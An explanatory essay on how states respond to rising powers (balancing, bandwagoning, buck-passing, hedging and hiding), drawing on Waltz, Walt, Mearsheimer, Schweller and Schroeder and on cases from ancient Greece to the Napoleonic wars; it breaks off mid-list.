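# Counter-coalitions against rising powers: when others unite, when they join the stronger side, and when they wait

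## Rising powers and the choices open to everyone else

A rising power is an actor, usually a state but sometimes a firm, whose share of the resources that matter grows faster than anyone else's. When two or more of the others ally to limit it, their alliance is a counter-coalition. The best-known cases come from modern Europe. McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, an explainer for a think tank that wants the United States to do less abroad, lists the Habsburgs of Spain and Austria, France under the Bourbons and under Napoleon, and Germany in both world wars. Each sought hegemony, meaning dominance over all the other states in its system, and each was eventually defeated by a coalition. The United States, however, achieved hegemony in its own region in the late nineteenth century. It had no great powers as neighbours, and those in Europe were an ocean away, which made it hard for them to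 interfere and gave them less reason to feel threatened.

Why some rising powers meet a coalition and others don't is an old question in international relations, and the answer matters a good deal for policy. If states unite against whoever is gaining power, then, as Schweller (1994) points out in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, conquest does not benefit the conqueror, and a great power that meddles in distant regions mostly unites the locals against itself. If states instead tend to join the winning side, one small loss can start a run of larger ones, and it may make sense to fight for places that have very little value in themselves. Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, was thinking of the second pattern when he warned the US cabinet in 1947 that if Greece fell to the Russians, the effects would reach Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of Western Europe.

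### Five actors, ten years

In an invented case, five actors share all the resources in a system. The largest holds 30 percent and gains two percentage points a year. The other four start with 17.5 percent each and each lose half a point a year. As a crude simplification, all actors turn resources into strength at the same rate, and a side with more resources can stop the other.

| Year | Rising power | Each of the others | Smallest coalition that outweighs it |
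|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 17.5 | two actors (35) |
| 2 | 34 | 16.5 | three actors (49.5) |
| 7 | 44 | 14 | all four (56) |
| 10 | 50 | 12.5 | none (all four only tie) |

None of the four can ever stop the rising power alone. In the first two years, any two of them can do it together. After that it takes three, from year seven it takes all four, and by year ten even all four cannot. Yet the rising power gains the same two points every year. This is gradual accumulation, which means gaining power in steps that are each too small to look like a bid for domination.

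Assuming that a bare majority is enough overstates the coalition's chances. In *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, a study of how states respond to possible threats, Savic and Shirkey observe that a coalition that wants to deter an opponent aims for supremacy rather than parity. If the four need a quarter more strength than the rising power, two of them are too weak from the start, and even all four together are no longer strong enough after year seven.

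The smallest sufficient coalition is also important in Savic and Shirkey's formal model. Governments in the model often do not know how strong the challenger is, so they cannot tell how many partners they need. The four actors in the table, by contrast, know how many they need.

### What the other four can do

Each of the four decides for itself, and the choices differ a lot in what they do to the arithmetic.

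Balancing means acting to limit a stronger or more threatening actor. Internal balancing is building up one's own strength. If the four could grow fast enough to hold the rising power to one point a year, they would have twenty years instead of ten. They could also turn more of what they already have into arms. External balancing is forming alliances, and McCallion also counts trying to keep rivals from allying with each other. The Cold War was mostly a contest of internal balancing. The Soviet Union could put more troops into Europe, and the United States tried to compensate with technology, above all nuclear weapons. There was no third great power whose allegiance could have shifted the balance.

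Scholars disagree about what counts as balancing. Savic and Shirkey restrict the word to military measures against a threat that has not yet materialised. On their definition, Belgium and the Netherlands did not balance against Nazi Germany, because they entered the war only when Germany invaded them, and fighting off an invasion is defence. Other writers also count "soft" balancing, such as a limited diplomatic front at the United Nations. Some insist that a balancer must join the weaker side. Savic and Shirkey reject that condition, pointing out that nearly everyone describes NATO as balancing, although the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union when it helped to found the alliance.

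Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger or threatening actor. Stephen Walt, whose work framed the modern debate, treated it as giving in to a threat. Schweller thinks this is too narrow. He argues that states balance to avoid losing what they have but usually bandwagon to get something they want, so a state may well join a rising power that does not threaten it. Savic and Shirkey allow for both motives, which seems sensible, since a small neighbour can fear a rising power and also hope to gain from joining it.

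Bandwagoning damages a coalition far more than neutrality does. If one of the four stays neutral from the start, the remaining three can still outweigh the rising power through year six. If that actor instead joins the rising power with its 17.5 percent, the pair starts with 47.5 percent against the other three's 52.5 and is ahead by year two.

Buck-passing means leaving others to oppose a threat. In year zero any two of the four are enough, and each would rather leave the task to two of the others. Geography can make this policy comfortable. McCallion describes how Britain, protected by the Channel, and later the United States, protected by two oceans, could leave most of the effort to the states nearest the danger and step in only when those states were failing. Unlike a bandwagoner, a buck-passer wants someone to stop the rising power, but it adds nothing to the coalition's strength until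 it steps in.

Hedging means keeping ties with the rising power while preparing against it, as Vietnam does with China. Savic and Shirkey note that Vietnam buys cheap manufacturing parts from China and that many poor Vietnamese farm workers live in southern China. Vietnam has also settled its land border with China. Yet it strongly encouraged Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, to speak up for freedom of navigation in the South China Sea at a regional meeting in 2010. Many Asian governments doubt how far the United States would go for them and avoid depending on it fully.

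Waiting can also be a policy. Savic and Shirkey call it "hiding" when a state recognises a threat and deliberately does nothing about it, perhaps hoping that the threat will pass or that the dangerous neighbour will turn its attention to another state. They also stress that states face this choice repeatedly. A government that intends to balance can still ask whether to begin this year or next, when its new weapons are ready or the other side's plans are clearer. These can be good reasons to wait, but in the table, postponing from year six to year seven raises the number of partners required from three to four. Responding too weakly or too late to a threat that a better effort would have stopped is usually called underbalancing.

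Governments' behavior rarely fits neatly into one category. The same government can arm, trade with its rival and wait for an ally to move first, all in the same month. The term "alignment" also has many meanings. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, counts more than thirty interpretations of it in the literature.

### Anarchy and relative power

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean that no authority stands above the actors, not that there is chaos. States under anarchy trade, sign treaties and keep most of them, but nobody enforces the treaties. In year three the rising power could promise, perhaps sincerely, to stop growing at 40 percent, or to treat everyone kindly once it gets to 50, but in year ten no court could hold it to its word. The lack of enforcement also weakens the coalition, whose members cannot compel each other to turn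 up. McCallion argues that no state can safely rely solely on the goodwill of others, so each has to look after its own security.

Firms are only loosely comparable to states, because courts enforce firms' contracts and governments can punish them. But as with states, no one orders a leading firm's rivals to combine against it.

Anarchy is also why relative power matters as well as absolute power. Absolute power is how much an actor has, and relative power is how much it has compared with the others. If the whole five-actor economy grows by 5 percent a year, each of the four smaller actors has about 16 percent more resources after ten years, but together they can no longer stop the fifth. Something milder has happened since the beginning of this century. The American economy has grown, but its share of world output, adjusted for differences in prices, fell from 20 to 15 percent while China's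 rose from 8 to 19, according to McCallion.

Output is only one measure of an actor's share of capabilities, meaning its portion of the system's total economic or military resources. The Correlates of War Project, a long-running data collection on interstate conflict, combines six indicators: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. Any such index is an approximation. Strength fades with distance, so a power may matter greatly to its neighbors and little to countries across an ocean. Willingness to fight also counts. Afghanistan, one of the poorest countries in the world, has outlasted Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, each of which found that holding the country was not worth the effort.

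### Behaviour and outcome

The number of actors that balance does not determine whether they stop the rising power. In year one, two of the four ally and the other two do nothing, yet the pair can stop the rise because it holds 34 percent against the rising power's 32. In year eight, three of the four ally, but they lose with 40.5 percent against 46.

A record of which states bandwagoned with a rising power, hid from it or allied against it does not show whether that power got its way. It can overcome an opposing alliance, or fail without facing one because of civil war or bad government.

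Nexon's (2009) review of four books on the subject, *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, separates balance of power theory from theories of power balances, which concern how power ends up distributed, and from theories of balancing, which concern what actors do. "Balance of power" can mean any existing distribution of power or a roughly even one, and Savic and Shirkey cite earlier scholars who found eight or nine separate meanings. "Balancing" is the safer word because it refers only to conduct, whether or not that conduct succeeds.

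### Three ways to grow

The table doesn't show how the rising power gains its two points a year. It may take them by conquest. It may get them by purchase and alliance, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France in 1803 and Alaska from Russia in 1867, or as a firm does when it buys a competitor. Or it may develop internally, by building factories, educating its people or making a better product.

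A percentage point of power counts the same however the rising power gains it, but the three routes look quite different to other states. Conquest has a victim, whose neighbours can wonder whether they are next. A purchase or an alliance has a willing seller or partner, so the people best placed to object have agreed. Either can also shift a lot of power at once. Absorbing one of the four other states in year zero would take the rising power from 30 to 47.5 percent, a larger gain than eight years of ordinary growth would bring. Internal development is hard to form an alliance against because it takes nothing from anybody, and the others' shares shrink only because the total has grown.

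### Where the theories part

Writers on rising powers take roughly three positions. Some, most prominently Kenneth Waltz and Stephen Walt, think other actors tend to unite against a power that becomes too strong or too threatening. Others think most actors join the stronger side or learn to live under it. A third group thinks opponents often have the means and motive to stop a rising power but fail to unite in time.

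Theories disagree about how large a share of power a rising actor must hold before others respond. A coalition may form only when the rising power passes some level, and there may be a higher level at which the others give up. One theory draws this as a curve on which an actor's safety rises with its power, then falls, then rises again. Theories also disagree about the speed of the rise. USC Libraries' *IR Paradigms, Approaches and Theories, A-F* summarizes balance-of-power theory as a prediction about rapid changes in power, especially attempts to conquer a region, and it is unclear what the theory predicts when an actor gains two percentage points a year for a decade. The remaining dispute is about intentions, specifically whether the four smaller actors would treat a trusted neighbour with 44 percent of the power differently from a feared one with the same share.

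## The case that others unite against a rising power

The idea is far older than the academic study of international politics. Around 353 BC Sparta was planning to break up Megalopolis, a young city in southern Greece with ties to Thebes, and both Sparta and Megalopolis sent envoys to Athens to ask for support. Although Athens had fought beside Sparta less than ten years earlier, Demosthenes, then at the start of his political career, urged the Athenians to help Megalopolis. He argued that Athens was safest when Sparta and Thebes were both weak, and that Sparta would not stay weak if it got its way in the south. The Athenians did not follow his advice, but many scholars consider the speech the first explicit formulation of balance-of-power theory, as Fiammenghi (2011) notes in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*.

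In his essay *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), David Hume argued that the Greeks fully understood the principle and that Athens regularly sided with the weaker power. Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until the Thebans won at Leuctra in 371 BC, and then it changed sides. Hume thought this policy was common sense, but he acknowledged that Rome was a very large exception. It conquered its neighbours one after another and never met the general alliance that its open ambition ought to have provoked.

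For Demosthenes and Hume, balancing was a wise policy that a government could adopt or neglect. Modern theorists make the stronger claim that states' position keeps pushing them towards it. They disagree about whether a neighbour's power is enough to provoke opposition or the neighbour must also look dangerous.

### Waltz's mechanism

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the power version its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He was a realist, who explained world politics mainly by power and the need for security. In his critical article *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), Mearsheimer, who proposed a rival theory, reduces Waltz's premises to two: states live under anarchy, and above all they want to survive. Waltz wrote that balance-of-power politics will prevail wherever both hold.

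The argument starts from self-help, meaning that under anarchy each state must see to its own safety. Each state has to watch what its neighbours can do, because what they want may change. When one of them gains ground, the others lose some safety even if nobody has threatened them. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz distinguishes his view from that of Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the previous generation, who regarded power as an end in itself. Waltz saw power as a means, and thought a state's first concern was to keep its place relative to the others.

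Waltz pointed out that the losers in a contest to lead a political party often rush to back the winner, because losing isn't dangerous and the winner has jobs to hand out. But among states, losing can be fatal, and the likely winner is the one the others have most reason to fear. He wrote that smaller states that are free to choose therefore "flock to the weaker side". They are more valued there and safer, provided that the coalition is strong enough to deter an attack. A state that joins the stronger side may get some of the spoils, but the partner it had reason to fear will usually get more.

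Waltz said he did not assume that governments are rational, since history is full of great powers behaving foolishly. He argued that competition leads them to balance, because states that ignore the balance of power suffer for it, while states that respond well to it tend to do better and are copied by others. His example was the Prussian general staff, a system of military planning that the major continental powers and Japan quickly copied after Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Britain and the United States didn't, which Waltz took as a sign that they stood outside the immediate competition.

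Waltz compared the international system to a market, where firms that can't keep up either learn from better ones or go bankrupt. He acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, since few states die while many firms do. Elimination can therefore explain rather little among great powers, so the argument depends mostly on imitation, which is slower and leaves governments room to draw the wrong lesson from another state's success.

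Together, these pressures can produce a balance that nobody intended. Waltz wrote that states form balances "whether or not they wish to". Suppose that in the five-actor case one of the smaller four arms itself because of an old border quarrel with the rising power. A second signs a defence pact with the first in return for cheap loans. A third copies the rising power's way of training officers because it works. None of them cares about the distribution of power in the system, yet together they have weakened the rising power's position.

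Waltz did not claim that a balance of power keeps the peace. Earlier writers had often conflated balance with peace, and Vasquez, in *The Power of Power Politics*, a critique of realism, credits Waltz with separating them. States may have to fight a war to restore a balance, and Waltz counted such a war as the balancing mechanism at work.

The lesson for a rising power is to stop expanding its power early. "In international politics, success leads to failure," Waltz wrote, because one state's excessive accumulation of power provokes others to oppose it. He recommended an "appropriate" amount of power, enough to be somewhat stronger than likely rivals. He also thought that wars of expansion had rarely been worthwhile since 1789. Mearsheimer points out that Waltz admired the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck for his restraint after 1870 but did not discuss the three wars that Bismarck fought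 before that restraint.

### Mearsheimer's version

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer adds three assumptions to Waltz's two: great powers always have some ability to attack each other, no state can be certain of another's intentions, and states are rational. He reaches a harsher conclusion than Waltz, arguing that because a state can never be sure its neighbours will stay friendly, no amount of power is clearly enough and the safest position is hegemony. A state should therefore take any chance to grow more powerful if it is likely to gain more than it loses.

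In Mearsheimer's theory, every great power would like to dominate its region, so each has reason to balance against any other that tries. Waltz's states oppose a rising power to protect their positions, while Mearsheimer's do so partly because they would like to be in its place. He thinks they often pass the buck first, leaving other states to resist the rising power, but step in if the danger grows.

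Mearsheimer argues that distance determines which states block a rising power. Armies have great difficulty crossing oceans to attack a great power on its own ground, so world hegemony is almost impossible, and the best a state can hope for is to dominate its own region and prevent any other state from dominating another. He considers the United States the only modern state to have dominated its own region. It then helped to defeat or contain Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and he expects it to lead most of China's neighbours in trying to contain China.

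Waltz and Mearsheimer agree that others will resist a state that makes a bid for hegemony, but disagree about whether the state is foolish to try. Waltz considers the German and Japanese bids of the twentieth century errors that the international system punished. Mearsheimer is more forgiving of expansion that has a fair chance of success. He cites Bismarck's wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870, which produced a Germany much stronger than the Prussia that had started them. These wars are also awkward for both theories, because no great power came to France's aid in 1870. Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, writes that the French went to war confident that Austria-Hungary would soon join them. Austria-Hungary stayed neutral, as Bismarck's diplomacy had encouraged it to do.

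### Threat as the provocation

Stephen Walt, who studied under Waltz, agrees that states usually balance but argues that they ally against the most threatening state, which need not be the strongest. He names four sources of threat.

Aggregate power is the total of a state's resources: its population, industry, armed forces and technology. This is roughly what Waltz meant by power, and Walt agrees that it is extremely important. Proximity matters too, since a middling power next door can be more worrying than a much stronger one overseas. Offensive capability is the ability to threaten another state's territory or independence without intolerable losses. Two states with equal resources can differ greatly in this ability if one has fast armoured divisions and the other has fortresses. The last source of threat is perceived intentions, because a state that seems bent on expansion will alarm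 others even if its resources are modest.

The four factors don't always go together. A rising power with 44 percent of the system's resources may be an ocean away, keep a mostly defensive army and have a record of leaving its neighbours alone. In Waltz's theory, that power is as dangerous as a neighbouring one with the same share of resources and an army built for attack, but in Walt's it is less dangerous.

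He gives two reasons for thinking that balancing is the norm. The first is that allying with states that cannot easily dominate you is safer than joining a threatening state, which adds to its resources and leaves you relying on its continued restraint. The second is that a new member has more influence in a weak coalition, which needs its help more than a strong one does.

Walt expects exceptions, mostly in three situations. Weak states are more likely to bandwagon, because they add little to a defensive coalition and can still suffer badly for joining one. A state may also bandwagon if no allies are available, or if the available ones would arrive too late. Finally, a government may believe that it can appease the threatening state, and that allying with it might divert the danger elsewhere. Finland is the usual example of the first two situations. It fought the Soviet Union twice between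 1939 and 1944, could not expect the West to rescue it, and signed a treaty of friendship with Moscow in 1948. Walt adds that states of all sizes are more willing to join the stronger side near the end of a war, when the outcome looks certain and there are spoils to share.

These exceptions weaken the theory a little, because "weak" and "appeasable" are easier to apply after the event than before it. Walt (1988), in *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation*, also softened the contrast between balancing and bandwagoning. He described them as ideal types, asked which one states lean towards, and allowed that a state may align with one side while staying on cordial terms with the other. This fits the hedging of countries such as Vietnam better than a strict choice does.

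If states balance against threats, a powerful country can make enemies by looking aggressive, and governments have often failed to see this. Walt recalls that Germany's leaders before 1914 ignored the possibility that France would ally with Russia, and later that Britain would reach an understanding with Russia, until their own conduct helped bring about both. Japan's leaders believed their pact with Germany and Italy would deter the United States from opposing Japanese expansion, but it made the Americans resist more firmly.

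### Western Europe in 1950

The early Cold War is the clearest case in which predictions based on power and predictions based on threat are opposite. According to Walt's 1988 article, the United States produced about 40 percent of gross world product in 1950 and the Soviet Union about 13.5 percent. The Americans had much stronger air and naval forces and a clear lead in deliverable atomic weapons. If states simply united against the strongest, France, Italy and the Low Countries should have leaned towards Moscow, but they joined NATO in 1949.

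Seen from Western Europe, Walt's four sources look like this:

| Source of threat | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | about 40% of world product | about 13.5% |
| Proximity | across the Atlantic | troops in eastern Germany |
| Offensive capability | bombers and warships, few soldiers in Europe | a large army that could advance overland |
| Perceived intentions | rapid demobilisation after 1945, economic aid | Communist governments imposed on Eastern Europe |

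Only the first row gives Western Europeans more reason to fear the Americans than the Soviets. The alignment also lasted beyond the shock of the late 1940s. By Walt's figures, in the 1980s the American side still led the Soviet side by more than three to one in output and nearly two to one in population, and spent about 15 percent more on defence. China had by then moved towards the American side, which widened the imbalance.

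A defender of the power version can answer that Waltz's theory mainly concerns great powers, and that the Soviet Union did balance, by arming. That may be right, but focusing on great powers removes most countries' choices from the evidence.

The better answer is based on where the power was, since the Soviet Union was by far the strongest state on the European continent. A theorist like Mearsheimer, who thinks that land armies threaten and oceans protect, can explain NATO from the second and third rows of the table without referring to intentions. So the case is strong evidence against judging power by world totals, but much weaker evidence that intentions matter. A cleaner test, which Walt's article points to, would compare two equally powerful states, one of which seems more aggressive. If others align against that one, power alone can't be the reason.

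Walt also cites the two world wars. At the start of the first, Britain, France and Russia together had 27.9 percent of world industrial production, against 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia dropped out and the United States came in, Germany's opponents had 51.7 percent. In the second, American, British and Soviet defence spending exceeded Germany's by about 4.5 to 1. Walt argues that others united against Germany because it was more dangerous, even though it was the weaker side. The argument is less convincing here, because Germany was again the strongest single power on the European mainland. An oversized coalition is also only weak evidence against the view that states unite against power, since coalitions have reason to want more than a bare majority.

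The two versions are also closer than their labels suggest. Glenn Snyder's review essay *Alliances, Balance, and Stability* (1991) points out that several standard works on the balance of power sometimes warn that a powerful state may develop aggressive intentions. These works treat power partly as a predictor of threat. Snyder also objects that Walt's argument doesn't fit the 1930s, when several East European states aligned with Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union signed a pact with it. Walt himself lists these cases as bandwagoning.

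### Vasquez's charge

John Vasquez, a political scientist who had criticised realism since the early 1980s, thought refinements like Walt's were protecting the theory from contrary evidence rather than improving it. Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, took his standard from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science. Lakatos argued that a scientist can always save a theory from a contrary observation by adding an assumption or redefining a term. The research is progressing if the repaired theory also predicts something new and the prediction turns out to be right. It is degenerating if each repair only explains away the observation that made it necessary.

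Vasquez then traces how other realists revised the theory. Waltz had made an unusually clear prediction that states balance against power and don't bandwagon. Walt's study of alliances in the Middle East found that states did not balance against power. Vasquez thinks Walt should have reported this as evidence against Waltz. Walt instead presented his balance-of-threat theory as a refinement, and in Vasquez's opinion the familiar word "balance" hid how much had changed. Schweller next argued that bandwagoning is more common than Walt allowed, and proposed a "balance of interests". Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder tried to explain the failure to stop Germany in the 1930s by arguing that when there are several great powers, they sometimes pass the buck, each leaving the others to resist the threat.

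Vasquez argues that some version of realism could eventually claim support from almost anything a state does, whether it balances against power, balances against threat, joins the stronger side or leaves the balancing to others. He compares this to betting on a coin toss under the rule "Heads, I win; tails, you lose." He sees a small example in Michael Mastanduno's study of American policy after the Cold War, which found that balance-of-threat theory better explained security policy and balance-of-power theory better explained economic policy. Vasquez would count both findings against realism.

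The charge is persuasive, but part of it depends on treating scholars who disagree as if they held one theory. Walt and Schweller have an ordinary disagreement about how common bandwagoning is, and evidence for one view counts against the other. A single theory that allowed for both views would predict nothing, but neither man holds such a theory. Vasquez accepts that a school of thought may contain rival theories, but he objects that this school's members never say what result would make them abandon it.

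One objection to Walt is that balance-of-threat theory may not predict anything beyond the cases that inspired it. Walt replied that it does, citing the fact that states did not balance against the United States during the Cold War. Vasquez answered that the theory was built to explain this kind of failure to balance power. He also thought it obvious that states oppose threats to themselves when they can. His dismissal seems too quick, because distance and the make-up of an army can be checked before anyone picks a side, so a researcher could use them to predict alliances that haven't formed yet. The theory is weakest on intentions, because it can't be proved wrong if the only evidence that a state looked aggressive is that others allied against it.

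### What Waltz's reply costs

Waltz had already rejected Walt's repair in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996), where he answered a suggestion that realists should use his theory to predict what particular governments will do. "My old horse cannot run the course", he wrote. A theory of international politics explains the pressures that act on every state in a similar position. Explaining why two such states react differently takes another kind of theory, one about their governments and societies. Adding threat or motives would bring in facts about individual states and so produce a different theory.

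Waltz replied to Vasquez a year later in *Evaluating Theories* (1997), accusing him of distorting Lakatos and of lumping all realists together although their assumptions differ. He also argued that the final test of a theory is explanation rather than prediction. In his view, facts cannot simply refute a theory, because it takes some theory to decide what the facts are. Jackson makes a similar argument in *Analyticism*. He describes most of the debate about Waltz's book as an effort to undo what Waltz had done, with both critics and followers adding details to a deliberately spare model so that it would predict the behavior of individual states.

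Waltz claims that power evens out again, and one determined opponent may be enough for that. The many states that joined the stronger side or did nothing therefore do not contradict his claim.

Waltz's own book contributed to the confusion. Fiammenghi finds two incompatible positions in it. In the chapter on the balance of power, Waltz presents balance as an outcome that may match no state's aims. In the chapter on how the system shapes its members, he stresses that competition makes states behave alike. If so, researchers should be able to observe this in individual states. He also wrote that balancing, not bandwagoning, is "the behavior induced by the system", which Vasquez understandably read as a prediction about behaviour.

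Limiting the claim to outcomes also leaves Waltz with much less evidence. There are thousands of alliance decisions but only a few serious bids for hegemony, and each is so complicated that historians argue about what decided it.

Mearsheimer makes a deeper objection. Great powers largely determine what happens in international politics, so a theory that can't predict what they will do is unlikely to predict the results reliably. Economists can predict the price of wheat without knowing what any one farmer will plant, but that works because there are a great many farmers and their mistakes tend to cancel out. Waltz's 1996 article compares international politics to a market with a few large firms, about which economists can say useful things "but nothing for sure". With five actors, one government's blunder can decide the outcome. Mearsheimer suggests that the theory is best at explaining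 how states ought to act, which would make it closer to Demosthenes' advice to Athens than Waltz wanted.

Waltz's theory is also weak on timing. The Soviet collapse in 1991 left the United States without an equal, which should have provoked opposition if the theory is right. Waltz expected it to come from China, Japan or both. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), which defends realism against critics who thought it obsolete, he maintains that a new balance will form but concedes that the theory cannot predict when. China has since become much stronger, which could be the balancing he had in mind. It could also be the normal growth of a large poor country whose economy has started to work, and the theory gives no way to tell the two apart. If no balance had formed, Waltz could have replied that it was still on its way. The four smaller actors in the table have until year ten,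 and the theory cannot predict whether a balance will form before then.

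## The case that others join or accept the stronger side

A balance can also fail to form because some governments would rather see the rising power win. In 1940 Stafford Cripps, the new British ambassador in Moscow, tried to persuade Stalin that German expansion endangered both their countries and that they should restore the European balance of power together. Stalin answered that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would do all he could to prevent its return.

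### Joining for gain

Schweller uses this exchange to support his claim that governments choose sides mainly by their political goals. Satisfied states join the side that defends the existing order, even if it is already the stronger one, while dissatisfied states join a rising power that promises to overturn that order.

Schweller thinks Walt's choice of cases led him to miss states that nobody threatens and that join the stronger side because they see something to gain. Walt studied the Middle East and Southwest Asia after 1945, where every state faced an outside threat the whole time, and asked whether each one resisted or gave in. Schweller borrows an image from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers, in which nearly everyone in a burning house runs for the exit. We learn little from this about what they want on an ordinary day.

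Louis XIV of France was good at working out what his neighbours wanted and offering it to them. In 1668 the Habsburg emperor Leopold I, who had good reason to fear France, signed a secret treaty with him to divide the Spanish empire. In 1670 Charles II of England agreed to attack the Dutch in return for £225,000 a year and land around the Scheldt estuary. Louis paid several German princes, Leopold promised neutrality in 1671, and Sweden allied with France in 1672. The Dutch had almost no allies left when the French army attacked that year.

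Schweller takes the peace of 1679, which Louis largely dictated, as a sign of how well this worked. But he passes over how quickly the friends Louis had bought left him. By early 1674 the emperor was fighting on the Dutch side and England had made peace. The payments isolated the Dutch long enough for Louis to invade but not to defeat them.

Schweller sorts states by how much they would sacrifice to gain something new (x) and how much they would sacrifice to keep what they have (y). He uses the difference, x − y, to place each state on a range from fully satisfied to insatiable, and he names four types after animals.

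| Type | What it will pay for | Usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | A lot to keep what it has, little to gain more | Balances or passes the buck |
| Lamb | Little for either | Appeases, follows the trend or keeps its distance |
| Jackal | A lot to keep what it has, even more to gain | Joins a likely winner for a share |
| Wolf | Far more to gain than to keep | Attacks, and others join it |

Jackals matter most to a rising power because they are too cautious to attack alone but greedy enough to follow a state that does. Hungary, for example, had lost most of its territory after the First World War and wanted it back. Germany and Italy awarded it a strip of southern Slovakia and part of neighbouring Ruthenia in 1938, and Hitler let it take the rest of Ruthenia in March 1939. By April, Hungary had joined the Anti-Comintern Pact, Germany's alignment against the Soviet Union, and left the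 League of Nations.

Some states join for other reasons. Lambs may fear being on the losing side. Others want to belong to what looks like the future. After Germany's victories in May 1940, a popular slogan in Japan was "Don't miss the bus". Still others, as Walt noted, join near the end of a war. Turkey declared war on Germany in February 1945 because the Allies would invite only countries that had declared war by 1 March to the founding conference of the United Nations.

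In all these cases, success brings more success. Schweller calls this positive feedback and compares it to a ball rolling downhill, whereas balancing pushes the ball back.

Schweller's scheme loses information by reducing each state's interests to a single difference. A state that values gains at 9 and what it already has at 10 gets the same score as one that values them at 1 and 2, although the first would fight hard and the second hardly at all. The types are also difficult to tell apart before states act. Schweller counts France in the 1930s as a lamb, alongside Austria and Czechoslovakia, but a satisfied great power with a large army sounds more like a lion. If France is a lamb only because it failed to resist, the label can't explain why it failed to resist. The theory does better with states like Hungary, whose government had demanded its old lands for years before anyone offered them.

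### Hiding and transcending

In 1994 Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, surveyed about three hundred years of European politics and concluded that states had balanced far less often than Waltz's theory implies. Many joined the stronger side. Many others hid by ignoring the threat, declaring neutrality or sheltering behind another power. Some tried to transcend the conflict by seeking laws or shared institutions that would remove the danger for everyone.

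The political scientists Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman challenged the survey in an exchange with Schroeder, published as Elman, Elman and Schroeder (1995), *History vs. Neo-realism*. The exchange covers several cases. During a crisis in the German empire in 1785, some of its smallest states could not have stopped Austria or Prussia by force, so they appealed to international law and tried to form a union of their own. After Peter the Great defeated Sweden, smaller powers joined Russia mainly to get a piece of the Swedish empire. Even William III, the Dutch and English ruler best known for leading coalitions against Louis XIV, made a deal with Louis to divide the Spanish inheritance.

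The Elmans replied that none of this refutes realism. They argued that the governments in Schroeder's cases considered what others could do to them, weighed costs and benefits, and looked after themselves. Hiding can be a sensible way to do that. Some realist theories also don't predict much balancing. Robert Gilpin, for example, thought that dominance by one state was normal because the others usually expect a challenge to fail. His view fits the absence of a military alliance against the United States after 1991.

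Schroeder objected that a theory which could accommodate every possible response was "the night in which all cows are black", and Vasquez made much the same complaint two years later. But there was little dispute about how often states balance, since the Elmans conceded that rare balancing is a real problem for Waltz.

How serious this problem is depends on whose choices count. Germany in 1785 had hundreds of tiny states that could not have balanced against anyone, and their hiding made little difference to the distribution of power. The choices of strong states matter most to a rising power, and the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France are the best test of those choices in Schroeder's period.

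### The wars against France, 1792–1814

Britain fought France for nearly all of this time, but the other great powers came and went.

| Years | Fighting France | With France, or neutral | How the round ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, the Dutch | Russia stays out | Prussia and Spain make peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
| 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria, Russia, the Ottoman Empire | Spain with France; Prussia neutral | Russia withdraws, France defeats Austria, Britain makes peace |
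| 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia | Bavaria, Baden, Württemberg and Spain with France; Prussia neutral | France wins at Austerlitz |
| 1806–07 | Britain, Prussia, Russia | Most other German states with France; Austria neutral | France defeats Prussia at Jena and Russia at Friedland |
| 1809 | Britain, Austria, Spanish and Portuguese forces | Russia and the German states with France; Prussia neutral | France defeats Austria at Wagram |
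| 1812 | Britain, Russia, Spanish and Portuguese forces | Austria and Prussia send troops to help France | Napoleon loses most of his army in Russia |
| 1813–14 | Britain, Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sweden, later Bavaria | A shrinking group of French allies | Napoleon abdicates |

In *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* (2001), Whiteneck argues that most of these switches were not bandwagoning. By his count, five of the seven states he studied fought France rather than joining it, and signed treaties only after crushing defeats. Spain's choice in the 1790s was to "join or die". Austria made terms in 1800 with French troops forty miles from Vienna. On this view, they were defeated states waiting for another chance to fight, which they repeatedly took. Austria spent 13 years at war with France, Russia 13 and a half, and Prussia eight.

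That describes Austria fairly well, but it fits the smaller German states badly. Bavaria signed its alliance with Napoleon in August 1805, almost two months before his first big victory of that war. In return for 20,000 soldiers, Napoleon promised to use every opportunity to increase the power of Bavaria's ruling house. Baden had already gained a good deal of land with French support in 1802 and 1803. Fear played a part too, but Bavaria feared Austria, which had tried to acquire it twenty years earlier.

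Prussia also fits poorly with the claim that states unite against a rising power. It stayed out of the war in 1805 and then, after Austerlitz, accepted Hanover from Napoleon, although Hanover belonged to the British king. It went to war with France only the following autumn. If Prussia had joined Austria and Russia in 1805, France would have faced three continental great powers at once, which did not happen until 1813.

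Russia sided with France both because it had been defeated and because it stood to gain. Tsar Alexander made peace at Tilsit in 1807 after losing at Friedland, and Napoleon then offered him gains, including Finland and freedom to act against the Ottomans in Europe. The tsar replied that he would be Napoleon's second against England. When Austria fought France again in 1809, Russia could have turned the war against France but didn't.

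Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo, whose argument Whiteneck sets out in order to dispute it, explain this pattern with a simple game. A neighbour chooses whether to join the coalition, and France chooses whether to reward or punish it. The neighbour's preferences, from best to worst, are:

1. to join the coalition and be rewarded anyway
2. to stay out and be rewarded
3. to join and be punished
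4. to stay out and be punished anyway

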